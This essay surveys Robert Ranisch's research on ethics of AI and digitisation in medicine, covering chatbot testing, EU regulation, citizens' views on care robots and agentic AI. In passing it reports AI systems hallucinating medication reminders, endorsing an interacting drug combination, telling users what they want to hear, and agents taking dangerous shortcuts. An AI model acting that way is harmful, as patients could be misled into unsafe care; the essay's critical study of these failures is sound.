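# Robert Ranisch on the ethics of artificial intelligence and digitization in medicine

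## Who Ranisch is and what his group at Potsdam studies

Robert Ranisch is a German philosopher and medical ethicist who studies how digital technology, and increasingly artificial intelligence, affects medicine. Since 2021 he has been tenure-track junior professor of medical ethics with a focus on digitization at the University of Potsdam. He writes mostly with others, most often Joschka Haltaufderheide, a research associate in his group. Their joint work includes a 2024 review of the ethics of language models in medicine. Other papers by Ranisch or his collaborators deal with AI agents and doctors' responsibility for AI errors.

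### From genome editing to digital medicine

Ranisch first wanted to study computer science, according to a 2021 portrait in the University of Potsdam's magazine *Portal Wissen*. He turned to the arts instead, and discovered ethics at the University of Jena, where he designed a logo for the ethics institute to earn money. He studied philosophy at Jena, Warwick and Oxford, and did his doctorate in biomedical ethics in Düsseldorf and Tübingen.

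In 2017 Ranisch became head of a research unit in Tübingen on the ethics of genome editing. Its hardest problem was germline intervention, a genetic change made so early in reproduction that the child passes it and its side effects on to all later generations. The problem became concrete in 2018, when Lulu and Nana, the first genetically modified babies, were born in China. Ranisch and his colleague Julia Diekämper discussed the issue with people in cinemas and pubs, and asked them to write greeting cards to the twins and to the researcher responsible. He sees a similarity between genome editing and computing, since genetic engineer and programmer "both enter into a code to change its information". However, nobody can withdraw an inherited genetic change the way a company can withdraw a faulty program.

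Alongside his research, he was managing director of the clinical ethics committee at Tübingen's university hospital. Such committees offer ethics consultation, in which a trained moderator brings together staff, relatives and, where possible, the patient to discuss a hard treatment decision, such as what would be best for someone who can no longer say what they want. Ranisch, Riedel and colleagues (2021) report in *Das Tübinger Modell der „Ethikbeauftragten der Station“* that the hospital made little use of this service. The committee received around 30 requests a year in a hospital with 1,585 beds and about 10,000 employees. Most requests came from doctors, and nurses were reluctant to ask. Wards tended to call only once a conflict was acute, and the moderators rarely learned how a case had ended.

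To address this, they began a pilot in 2020 to train a nurse on every ward as a contact for ethical questions. They chose nurses partly because doctors rotate between wards. Their account of the problem draws on fifteen years of practice and on conversations with staff, and they describe some of this evidence as anecdotal. They expected the pilot to reduce nurses' moral distress, but this was still a hypothesis when they wrote. In much of his later work, Ranisch returned to the idea behind the pilot, that ethical questions should be handled where the work is done and not only by outside experts.

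### From "whether" to "how"

In the 2021 portrait, Ranisch proposed that ethicists of new technologies ask "How can we do this well?" instead of beginning, as they usually do, by asking whether a technology is permissible. He argued that the responsibility of the people who act lies in the question of how to act well. He also held that no one can stop scientific progress, or wants to.

This makes good sense for a technology already in wide use. By 2026, when the University of Potsdam published *My Doctor, the Chatbot?*, an interview with Ranisch, growing numbers of people were taking health questions to freely available chatbots, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing into the healthcare market. Advice on how to make the answers safer might have some effect, while a philosopher's verdict that patients ought not to ask ChatGPT about a rash would have very little.

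The new question, "How can we do this well?", assumes that we will do it and so leaves out the cases where we should not. Some tools may bring too little benefit to justify their risks, however carefully they are designed, and some may put the risk on people who never agreed to it. The premise about progress is also weaker than it sounds, because in the same conversation Ranisch named nuclear energy and the combustion engine as cases where it had been possible to backpedal. It would be unfair to treat a remark in a university magazine as a finished theory, and he plainly did not think everything should be allowed. He wanted a broad public debate on germline interventions, which would be pointless if only one outcome were open. Still, his proposal lacks an account of what evidence would lead us to stop asking how to do something and ask again whether to do it.

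### The professorship and its network

Ranisch's post is in the Faculty of Health Sciences Brandenburg, which the University of Potsdam runs jointly with the Brandenburg Medical School and the technical university in Cottbus. He was the faculty's first newly appointed professor. In a 2025 student job notice, the university says the professorship covers the ethics of medicine and the health sciences as digital technology, big data and automation spread, with a further interest in the ethics of biotechnology.

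The publications are more specific than this broad remit. *Newsletter Nr. 3* of the German Academy for Ethics in Medicine (AEM) lists a chapter by Ranisch and Leonie Bossert on robots with sham features that may deceive people. It also lists one by Haltaufderheide and Ranisch on "disease interception", the treatment of a disease before it causes symptoms. Its title is a question about whether a person in that position is "not quite ill, not quite free". When he took up the post, Ranisch raised a related worry that, although phones and smartwatches collect valuable health data, permanent tracking can change how people see themselves and relate to doctors and nurses.

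The group does much of its practical work in the Digital Medical Ethics Network, a joint project with Tübingen that the Volkswagen Foundation is funding from November 2022 to October 2027. The project description, University of Tübingen's *Digital Medical Ethics Network*, lists three parts: a curriculum for universities, a research hub, and trials of digital services for ethics consultation. The argument for funding is that medical ethics is a small subject in a weak institutional position, so other disciplines and commercial actors increasingly take over questions about responsible digitization, "with detrimental effects on the quality of the resulting output". The description gives no example of these effects, and applicants for funding have an obvious interest in claiming them. The observation that medical ethicists have had little training in the technical sciences is easier to accept.

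The consultation service is the part that patients may use themselves. BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg's *Digital Medical Ethics Network launches ethics counselling in Brandenburg* describes it as the state's first remote service of its kind. Brandenburg has more than 50 hospitals and many care facilities scattered over long distances. Hard end-of-life decisions also come up in care homes and family practices, which often have no ethics committee. Patients or professionals contact a central office by telephone or through a website. A team of medical ethicists and trained doctors then either arranges help on site or moderates the discussion by video.

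This addresses access, one of the obstacles Ranisch had seen in Tübingen, but it may make it harder to learn what became of a patient. Moderators from the same hospital seldom found out, so a team joining by video from many kilometres away will have to work harder to do so. The group planned to analyse its experience after a year.

Ranisch and Haltaufderheide also teach people who will build the technology. In summer 2024 they taught *Ethics in Digital Health and Technology*, a compulsory course for digital health students at the Hasso Plattner Institute, a computing institute in Potsdam. The course covered accountability and transparency in medical AI, fairness in big data, the privacy of health apps, robots, and professional responsibility. It ended with methods for including ethical analysis in the design process.

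### Citizens on robots in elderly care

In spring 2024 the group asked people outside the profession what matters to them when robots enter elderly care. The health ministry paid for the project. Over three weekends, residents of Potsdam studied the subject, questioned eleven experts and wrote a declaration with 20 demands, which the University of Potsdam published as *Erklärung Potsdamer Bürgerinnen und Bürger zur Robotik in der Altenpflege* (2024). The residents focused on social robots, which are built to interact with people and keep them company, and often look like an animal or a human.

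The citizens wanted such robots only where they have a proven benefit for both the carer and the person in care, and never as a replacement for human care. They asked for independent long-term studies, including studies of negative effects, and for thorough research on the psychological and physical consequences before any widespread use. But in the same first demand, they also called it necessary to push ahead with introducing the robots, which is in tension with their finding that the evidence was still insufficient.

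The citizens said that people should be able to set down in an advance directive which tasks a robot may perform for them, and that those who refuse must receive equally good care. They could not agree on whether a robot may be used unless the person objects, or only after the person has consented. Because someone with dementia might mistake a humanlike robot for a living being, they allowed its use in such cases only under supervision. Even if the person had consented in writing earlier, the carer must also judge that the robot does them no harm.

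Sakowsky (2024), in *Citizens' declaration on robotics in geriatric care*, writes that the wider research project aims to offer guidance on where it may be responsible, or even necessary, to supplement or replace care work with robots. The citizens, taking part in Ranisch's own format for public participation, struck out "replacing", a kind of rejection for which his 2021 question had left little room.

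It is unclear how much weight the result deserves. The city drew 3,500 addresses at random, and 62 people replied, fewer than 2 percent. From these the organisers drew 25 by lot, balancing age, gender and experience of care; four dropped out, and 21 signed. Even with this balancing, almost everyone on the panel had cared enough to answer a letter. Ranisch led the project and was also one of the experts who addressed the citizens, whose passage on liability cites his testimony and that of two others. However, outside moderators ran the sessions, and the organisers state that the citizens wrote and adopted the text themselves. The organisers also do not claim that a panel of this size can replace the wider public debate.

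Participants handed the declaration to the ministry on 15 July 2024. BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg's *Citizens' Council on robotics in geriatric care* reports that Ranisch's team would follow it with an ethics guideline. The group has since reviewed the ethics of social robots in care for older people, in a paper that PhilPeople lists for 2026 in *Medicine, Health Care and Philosophy*.

### The federal ethics committee

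Ranisch also sits on a national body, the Specialised Ethics Committee for Special Procedures. The committee began work on 1 July 2025 and is part of the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices. BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg's *Potsdam medical ethicist Robert Ranisch appointed to specialised ethics committee* describes its task as the ethical evaluation of complex clinical trials; the committee does not regulate AI.

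According to the German health ministry's call for members, *Interessenbekundung als Mitglied in der Spezialisierten Ethik-Kommission für besondere Verfahren*, the committee reviews first-in-human trials of new drugs, trials of advanced therapies such as gene therapies, trials that combine several sub-studies under one overarching protocol, and trials on which the European Medicines Agency's emergency task force has advised. It also assesses studies of diagnostic tests that are needed to use a drug under its review safely and effectively. Members serve unpaid for five years. Ranisch's background in genome editing is at least as relevant to this work as his writing on chatbots.

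The committee was set up under Germany's Medical Research Act, which is meant to speed up drug research, but it must also protect trial participants. Some doctors have criticized the new body, according to the *Jahresbericht 2025* of the Ärztekammer Westfalen-Lippe, the medical chamber for Westphalia-Lippe.

### The basic concepts and three open questions

The AI systems the group has recently studied are mostly large language models (LLMs), systems trained on large amounts of text to produce language, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their best-known fault is that they hallucinate, meaning they make fluent, confident statements that are false or made up. In medicine, an LLM might state a drug dose that appears in no guideline just as confidently as a correct one, and a layperson would have little chance of telling the two apart.

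Clinical decision support is older than LLMs and covers any software that advises a health professional about a particular patient, for example by warning that two prescriptions should not be taken together. The professional then decides. This is one form of human oversight, in which a person checks an AI system's output or action and can correct or stop it. It works only if that person has the knowledge to notice a mistake and the time to look for one. When a patient asks a chatbot at home, there may be no such person to check the answer.

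Patient autonomy is a patient's ability and right to make informed decisions about their own care. Medicine protects it mainly through informed consent, in which the patient learns what a treatment involves, its risks and the alternatives, and then freely agrees or refuses. The Potsdam citizens applied this idea to robots when they asked for accessible information and a real option to decline.

The first question about chatbots is how to govern them, including what tests a health chatbot should pass and who should monitor it once millions of people use it. A system that advises, reminds and acts on a patient's behalf could strengthen that patient's autonomy or subtly weaken it, and nobody yet knows how it will affect trust between patients and doctors. The citizens insisted that care workers should not be liable for a robot's errors, and they welcomed a new EU directive on product liability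 that focuses on the manufacturer instead. Rules on legal liability for care robots do not settle who is morally responsible when medical AI causes harm, or whether a doctor who relies on an AI system is in the same position as a nurse who works beside a machine.

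## How health chatbots should be tested and governed

The group's early work on this question includes a systematic review, Haltaufderheide and Ranisch's *The ethics of ChatGPT in medicine and healthcare* (2024). The two authors searched six databases and several preprint servers in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release. They kept 53 of the 796 records they found and sorted them into four fields of use: clinical work such as diagnosis, support for patients, support for health professionals and researchers, and public health.

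The review now documents a very early stage of the debate. The authors list 22 of the 53 records as preprints and only ten as peer-reviewed, and many of the rest are letters or editorials. Most of this literature dealt with what ChatGPT might do, since hardly anyone was using it in clinics yet. Some of it is out of date, such as the complaint that most LLMs could not ask a user to clarify a question.

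The review's two conclusions have held up better. The first concerns human oversight, a demand made in many of the papers. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch agreed with it but thought it was not specific enough. They wanted ethicists to work out what oversight is acceptable for each kind of use, depending on who the user is, how much harm a mistake could do, how accurate the system must be and what the alternative would be. A doctor who asks an LLM to summarise a ward round was in the room and can correct the summary, but a parent who asks about a feverish child at night has much less to check the answer against.

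German internists now set similar limits on AI in their own work. Claus Vogelmeier, who chairs the digital commission of the German Society of Internal Medicine, sees documentation as the obvious use, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *DGIM mahnt zu besonnenem Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026). In diagnosis and treatment planning, he would accept AI only as an additional opinion that a doctor always checks, and he still considers medical decisions without a doctor's control too risky. But this safeguard does little for a parent using a chatbot at home. If nobody can check each answer, the chatbot has to be checked before release and monitored continuously afterwards.

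### The social experiment

In their second conclusion, Haltaufderheide and Ranisch describe the spread of LLMs in medicine as a social experiment, meaning the introduction of a technology whose benefits and harms can be fully known only after wide use. They say they use the term descriptively, but they also draw on it to advise introducing LLMs step by step, learning at each step, and respecting ethical limits. They also ask whether the present experimental use is necessary and justified at all, which is the "whether" question that Ranisch had wanted to move away from in 2021.

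The idea comes from van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), which starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know how it will affect society. By the time they know, it may be so well established that changing it is very hard. Better prediction helps only up to a point, so van de Poel recommends introducing the technology gradually, monitoring its effects and making changes in response.

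This exposes people to unknown harm, much as a medical trial can. To find what would make it acceptable, van de Poel reviewed three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Common Rule) and matched their articles to four principles of medical ethics. He then adapted the duties to technologies, which often have no single experimenter or list of participants. He arrived at sixteen conditions, which the table condenses.

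| Principle | In research on people | For a new technology |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other way to get the knowledge; monitoring; readiness to stop | Other tests first; monitoring; readiness to change or stop; gradual growth; no lock-in |
| Doing good | Benefit to society; sound method; qualified researchers | Reasonable hope of social benefit; clear responsibilities |
| Respect for autonomy | Individual informed consent; right to withdraw | Information; approval by a democratically legitimised body; a say in how the experiment runs; a way out |
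| Justice | Fair selection; protection of vulnerable people; compensation | Protection or special benefit for vulnerable people; fair sharing of risks; reversible or compensated harm |

The biggest change is to consent, where van de Poel replaces individual consent with collective approval. He gives three reasons why individual consent fails for new technologies: it may be impossible to find everyone affected, each of them could veto something that benefits many others, and the information they would need may not exist yet. He uses the right to withdraw and the conditions on justice to stop a majority from sacrificing a few. He intends each of his conditions as a duty that a stronger moral reason can override, not as an item on a checklist.

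### Who agreed, and who can stop it?

The case against individual consent is strongest for something like a chemical plant, which one neighbour's refusal would block for everybody. Each chatbot user could in principle consent, because people who distrust the chatbot can avoid it without taking it away from anyone else. But users lack the information to do so, since nobody can tell them how often the chatbot gets a question like theirs wrong.

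Avoiding generative AI is also getting harder because many search engines now have it built in, as Ranisch points out in his July 2026 interview with the University of Potsdam. Some of the people at risk never chose to use it, such as a small child whose parent asks a chatbot a question. Collective approval has not made up for this lack of choice, since OpenAI released ChatGPT without seeking such approval. A citizens' council like the one in Potsdam could give users a say, but it would need the authority to approve or stop a product.

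For now, the company that runs a health chatbot mostly decides when to stop it. Ranisch mentions that Google switched off its AI summaries for health searches after some of them gave wrong and even dangerous advice. So stopping is technically easy, but the decision lay with a firm that has a commercial interest in carrying on. Doorn, Spruit and Robaey (2016), in *Editors' Overview*, summarise Jan Bergen's argument that a responsible experiment must have reversible consequences. A company can withdraw a model within hours, but that cannot undo the harm to someone who stayed at home with a stroke because of the model's advice.

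Even if all of this could be arranged, calling something an experiment does not by itself oblige anyone to do anything. Medical researchers have special duties because they deliberately expose people to risk to learn something. A company that sells a chatbot also exposes people to risk, but it may not be trying to learn anything about their health. Two philosophers make related points in the collection that Doorn and colleagues edited. Hansson distinguishes scientific experiments from mere observation, and Kroes argues that "control" loses its usual meaning when the experiment is a whole society.

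Van de Poel's answer is that the duties come from the four principles, not from the word "experiment". Anyone who exposes many people to unknown harm should watch for it and be ready to stop.

The word "experiment" can mislead because it suggests that somebody is recording the results, and often nobody keeps a record when a patient follows bad advice at home and gets worse. The review also appeals to the duties that health professionals owe their patients, but these bind doctors and hospitals, not software companies. Duties for companies that make consumer chatbots would have to come mainly from law.

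### What the tests have found

Van de Poel's first condition is to use other reasonable tests before exposing the public. *Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns*, a preprint case study by Ranisch and Haltaufderheide (2024), illustrates how easily a product can reach the market without them. They tested a commercial care app that connects ChatGPT to Pepper, a humanoid robot. Four testers, speaking German, tried to get a medication reminder from the app, although it had no function for this.

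When the testers asked directly, the robot confirmed a reminder in all 154 completed attempts. It also confirmed one in all 28 completed conversations that began with a neutral question such as "Who are you?", and in 26 of these it brought up medication unprompted. In a third test, the testers played a care home resident and talked freely. The robot confirmed a reminder in 28 of 36 completed runs, and each time it also agreed to remind the user to take ibuprofen together with torasemide, a diuretic that interacts with ibuprofen.

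The tests covered one app on one robot, the testers were looking for the fault, and no resident missed a pill. But the hallucination appeared in every direct attempt, so it was not a rare accident, and the developer marketed the app as a way to relieve nursing staff. In pretests in August 2024, ChatGPT correctly declined such requests in English but accepted them in German, so a single round of tests in English would have missed the fault. A few days later, the testers could no longer reproduce it in the paid version.

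In the interview, Ranisch also mentions early studies of emergencies, without naming them. He recalls results so good that his team wondered whether ChatGPT had seen the cases in training. The description fits *ChatGPT, Can You Help Me Save My Child's Life?* (Bushuven, Bentele and colleagues, 2023), of which he is the last author. The team wrote 22 cases, 20 of them emergencies in children, and gave each three times to ChatGPT and three times to GPT-4. The models gave the right diagnosis in 94 percent of the 132 runs, which matches Ranisch's recollection. But they were worse at telling a parent what to do. They gave correct first-aid advice in 63 percent of runs, and reliably gave the right advice on calling an ambulance in only 12 of the 22 cases.

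Those models are long obsolete, and newer tests have mixed results. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors rated 888 answers from four chatbots and judged between 5 and 13 percent unsafe, depending on the chatbot. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version for consumers, in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with 60 cases under 16 conditions each. It recommended too little urgency in 52 percent of emergencies, according to the abstract in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. *CARE-Bench* (2026), citing the same test, reports that ChatGPT Health's advice was too cautious in 65 percent of harmless cases.

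OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people typically use the product, Pulse Today reported. The company has an interest in saying so, but *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) makes a similar case in detail. The test kept the chatbot from using outside information and forced its answers into a template, and whoever wrote the cases had already done much of the symptom sorting. A different test, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), found that chatbots underestimated the urgency of only about 6 percent of emergencies. It covered other illnesses and other chatbots, so format alone cannot explain the difference in results. But a regulator who relied on either number alone could be badly misled.

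### From test cases to real users

Ranisch's main claim about testing is that chatbots assess symptoms well under ideal conditions, but that this performance has not carried over to ordinary users. A randomised trial of 600 lay people in Germany gives this claim some support. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed each participant a real patient's description of symptoms and asked whether to seek emergency care, see a doctor or treat the problem at home. Participants then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and decided again. The share of correct decisions stayed about the same with ChatGPT (54.8 percent before, 54.2 percent after) but rose from 53.2 to 64.5 percent with Ada.

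In March 2024, the participants read an answer that the researchers had obtained in advance from a model that is now old, rather than chatting with it themselves. The trial therefore leaves out the part of the interaction that worries Ranisch most, in which a layperson has to decide what to tell the chatbot. It does show that advice can fail to improve a decision even when the researchers have entered the symptoms properly. Ada's result is a reason not to dismiss digital advice in general.

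In a newer study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), all at Google, analysed chatbot conversations with 802 American adults who were preparing for their own doctor's visits. Some used a chatbot that had been given minimal instructions. The others used the same model with instructions to gather background, explain what to expect and draw up questions for the doctor. In the second group, 74 percent felt prepared afterwards, compared with 57 percent in the first. Doctors who did not know the study's design also rated the second group's preparation as comprehensive more often (67 versus 51 percent), and they rated safety as high in both groups.

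So a model's safety and usefulness depend partly on the product around it, and testing the model alone may be a poor guide to either. But every participant used AI, so we cannot conclude from the study whether a chatbot is better than pen and paper. The study also did not test the riskier decision of whether to see a doctor at all. The doctors' ratings and the users' own ratings were not significantly correlated, so a company that monitors only user satisfaction could miss bad advice. Evidence on what people go on to do is also scarce, since the studies of self-diagnosis in *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* mostly measured intentions.

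These trials support Ranisch's caution, but not the unqualified claim that chatbots fail with real users. Ranisch is cautious, but he also sees "a lot of potential" in chatbots that complement doctors, for example by documenting ward rounds in language patients understand, as he said in the University of Potsdam interview. He can imagine a doctor prescribing an avatar that asks a patient at home every day about symptoms, sleep and medication. He also regards freeing up staff time as ethically necessary.

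### Release now or approve first?

Some people would release health chatbots quickly. Their best argument is that chatbots should be compared with the care people actually get. Many people have no doctor, or none they can afford, and others wait months for a therapist. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch report the hope that LLMs could help in poorer countries, especially in mental health, where the present alternative is often nothing. Bushuven and colleagues cite studies in which emergency call operators, triage nurses and family doctors fell well short of the 95 percent accuracy that the team had demanded of ChatGPT. They also marked driving a child with a neck injury to hospital as a mistake, but where there are no ambulances, this may be the child's only chance. On this view, delaying the release of chatbots also harms people, and that harm is easy to overlook.

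This argument is serious but not sufficient. The review's first conclusion already accepts its core by counting the available alternative among the things that matter. But a chatbot is better than nothing only if people decide better with it than without it, and in the German trial ChatGPT made no difference. People without a doctor also have nobody to catch a mistake, so the lack of a doctor increases the possible harm as well as the possible benefit. The argument also cannot justify the same release in Berlin, where people can see doctors.

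The opposite position is that a chatbot should be approved as a medical device before anyone uses it for medicine. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide cite Gilbert and colleagues, who argued for this in 2023. Patients cannot judge a fluent answer for themselves, and for the same reason they are not expected to test their own pacemakers. Requiring approval would also settle who may stop the experiment, because an authority could refuse or withdraw approval. Ranisch shares the underlying worry that chatbots now offer functions we would expect only from carefully tested medical devices, which they usually are not.

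EU law, as adopted, only partly covers health chatbots, because its requirements depend on what a product is for. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, and the manufacturer's instructions and advertising are evidence of that intention. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an independent assessment before sale. The AI Act of 2024 treats AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk and imposes requirements for risk management, data and human oversight. It also lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk.

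A general chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose normally falls outside these rules. Its provider must still make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce risks. These duties do not include clinical testing. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to both laws, including a later start for the high-risk duties.

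Oddly, a symptom app needs approval to give advice about chest pain, but a general-purpose chatbot can give the same advice without it. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 poll in which 32 percent of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information within the previous year, so no maker can claim to be surprised by this use. Yet it would be hard to require approval before any medical use of a product that can answer almost anything and whose behaviour may change within days. Its maker might respond by blocking health questions, including the many that the chatbot answers well.

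A workable rule would probably require approval for products sold for health. For general chatbots, it would probably require repeated tests with lay users in several languages, reports of serious harm, and an outside authority that can order changes. This would be close to van de Poel's conditions. Someone would still have to decide how many missed emergencies are too many, and neither his framework nor the Potsdam review gives a number.

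## What AI agents and constant health monitoring could do to autonomy and trust

The chatbots discussed so far give advice, and a person then decides what to do with it. Newer systems can also act, for example by ordering a test or adjusting a dose. In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), Ranisch and Sabine Salloch, a medical ethicist at Hannover Medical School, ask how such systems could change the moral rules of medicine as well as its safety. The paper is a conceptual preprint with arguments and forecasts but no original data.

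### From advice to action

Ranisch and Salloch use "AI agent" for a single system that performs a specific task. Agentic AI is a network of such agents that together pursue a goal over many steps and take actions as well as provide information. Typically one agent, the orchestrator, divides the work among specialised agents and settles conflicts between them. Engineers call such a system autonomous when it works with little or no human intervention. This differs from patient autonomy, which may decrease as the system becomes more autonomous.

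Their main example comes from Moritz, Topol and Rajpurkar, who in 2025 imagined a woman with pelvic pain. One agent acts as her general practitioner and looks at her symptoms and data from her wearable device. Others cover surgery, radiology and pathology, while others coordinate her care, book appointments and give advice from her health insurer. According to the podcast Code & Cure, if agents disagree, for instance over a CT scan or an ultrasound, a supervisory agent helps weigh the evidence and a human doctor makes the final decision.

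The patient is hypothetical. When Ranisch and Salloch wrote, researchers had tried only a few agent networks in healthcare, but that is changing quickly. In June, *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* (Topol, 2026) described two new systems that do much more than help with diagnosis. In August, *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents* (Stroud and Sharp, 2026) listed diagnosis, triage, documentation and scheduling among the tasks that agents already support.

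### Changes in morality itself

Suppose the general practitioner agent misreads a symptom, the radiology agent builds on the mistake, and the woman gets the wrong scan. This violates a standard we already hold, that patients should not suffer from avoidable errors. Ranisch and Salloch call such effects morally relevant consequences, and they include hallucinations, bias, stolen data and agents that take dangerous shortcuts to reach their goal among them.

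They use "moral consequence" to mean a change in the standard itself. One of their precedents is mechanical ventilation. Once a machine could keep a body breathing, doctors had to reconsider what counts as death. Philosophers call this techno-moral change, meaning that a technology changes moral beliefs and practices. The term is descriptive, so someone can show that a technology has changed our morality without thinking the new morality is better.

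Most research on how technology changes morality studies past changes, such as the contraceptive pill's effect on sexual morality. Ranisch and Salloch consider future changes, an approach they call "informed speculation", a phrase from the philosopher John Danaher. They also adopt Danaher and Sætra's idea that technology can change morality in three domains: how people make decisions, relate to each other and perceive the world. Nobody can confirm such forecasts yet, but evidence about older medical AI can make them more or less plausible.

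### Decisions: new duties and new costs

If the network diagnosed pelvic pain better than a gynaecologist working alone, consulting it might become a duty rather than an option, and a gynaecologist who ignored it might come to look negligent.

The evidence for such a duty depends on the task. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a single-author narrative review, Sánchez (2026) reports a large Swedish trial in which AI support raised breast cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading the images by 44 percent. But Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, the kind that pelvic pain requires. In that trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written cases and doctors without it scored 74 percent, a difference that was not significant.

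GPT-4 on its own scored 92 percent in the same trial, and today's models are far stronger. If that result held for real patients, doctors might have a duty to interfere less with the AI. That would challenge human oversight more seriously than a duty to consult the AI would.

The network also works better with more information about the woman, so Ranisch and Salloch expect patients to trade privacy for effective treatment. Pelvic pain can involve facts about sex, pregnancy or past abuse that she would tell a gynaecologist in confidence but never an insurer, whose agent belongs to the same network. Because she is in pain and refusing may delay her diagnosis, her agreement is less free than it looks.

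Doctors would also have the new job of overseeing the network, which Ranisch and Salloch compare to supervising junior colleagues or a whole team. Doctor and patient would have to decide which tasks to hand over, and what to do when the doctor disagrees with the network. Doctors would still need good judgement of their own to do all this.

### Do doctors lose their skills?

Ranisch and Salloch write that "possible deskilling effects" on doctors are already documented, citing *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps, which was then on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months before the tool arrived and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors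 had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before the tool arrived and 22.4 percent afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The result is worrying, but the study was retrospective, and the two patient groups differed in sex and in the reasons for their examination. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

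A Norwegian trial published four months after the preprint, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 percent of patients before the AI period and in 30.0 percent after it. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. He and his Norwegian colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI.

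If they are right, the Polish situation is more relevant to agents, since doctors would keep using the network while trying to catch its mistakes. Still, spotting polyps on a screen is a narrow visual skill, and we can't learn much from either study about diagnosing pelvic pain. Ranisch and Salloch expect more autonomous agents to make deskilling worse, which is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it.

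### Relationships and perception

In an agent network, the relationship between patient and doctor expands to include many parties, some of them machines that interact mainly with each other. The woman might talk to her personal agent every day and see her gynaecologist twice. She would then expect the gynaecologist to explain and vouch for recommendations from elsewhere.

She might also expect the gynaecologist to sound like the agent. Language models tend to be friendly and confident and to agree with users, and Ranisch said in the University of Potsdam interview that they often tell us what we want to hear. Pelvic pain can be hard to explain, and an honest doctor may have to admit they don't know the cause yet. She could mistake this honesty for incompetence if she is used to an agent that always has an answer.

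The third domain, perception, includes how people understand empathy. Some studies have found that people rate chatbots' answers as more empathic than doctors'. Ranisch and Salloch worry that people could come to see empathy as a technical performance, and that patients and staff would then value human presence less. Medical authority could also weaken. If patients see the network as more accurate than the doctor and better at explaining, the doctor becomes one adviser among several and may lose the final say over treatment.

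### Can a machine care for a patient?

In *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, Kreitmair (2025) argues that chatbots cannot give patients recognition, a concept she takes from Hegel and considers more basic than empathy. She regards recognition as a precondition for honesty and for respect for a patient's autonomy, and argues that patients are entitled to expect mutual recognition in a clinical encounter. She finds it absurd and alienating that designers nevertheless make chatbots imitate the way humans express it.

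Others care more about the effect on patients. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, acknowledge serious pitfalls but argue that simulated empathy could improve people's lives and lacks some of the biases of human empathy. One participant in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, would rather not tell a human doctor certain things "for risk of being judged". By contrast, a respondent in a study of psychiatrists said they would feel lonely if they sought help and were offered a robot. Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues (2025) cite this response in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*.

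Kreitmair's objection is strongest when a patient takes the imitation for the real thing, and weaker when someone knows they are talking to a machine and prefers it. But telling people that a machine wrote an empathic reply makes them value it less, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. Ranisch takes a middle position in the interview, calling a therapy chatbot a simulation that is sometimes effective but does not replace a trusting relationship. He also notes that freely available chatbots are not bound by confidentiality, so the participant who fears a doctor's judgement may have less privacy with a chatbot than with a doctor.

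Karches (2018), in *Against the iDoctor*, rejects machine care more completely. Drawing on Martin Heidegger and Albert Borgmann, he compares it to central heating, which provides only warmth, while a hearth also gives a family shared work and skills to learn. He argues that an AI doctor would likewise deliver diagnosis and treatment as commodities and remove the relationship in which doctor and patient work out together what to do. Doctors would no longer need to develop practical wisdom, which they acquire partly from their patients. He accepts that AI may one day be safer and more efficient, but he thinks that judging primary care by efficiency overlooks much of its purpose.

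Part of Karches's case is out of date. He thought that AI would treat everyone with arthritis of the knee alike, and he gave simple English sentences that computers of the time could not handle. Current language models handle such sentences easily and can take a patient's circumstances into account. His argument about commodities does not depend on what AI can do, but it compares AI with an attentive doctor who has time, and Karches himself complains that many doctors now work as if on a production line.

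The American doctor and bioethicist John Lantos has described being a patient with a life-threatening illness. His doctors followed the evidence and offered him choices, but he found chatbots better at helping him understand what was happening. He expects doctors to become the technicians of medicine while AI gathers the data, counsels the patient and discusses the prognosis.

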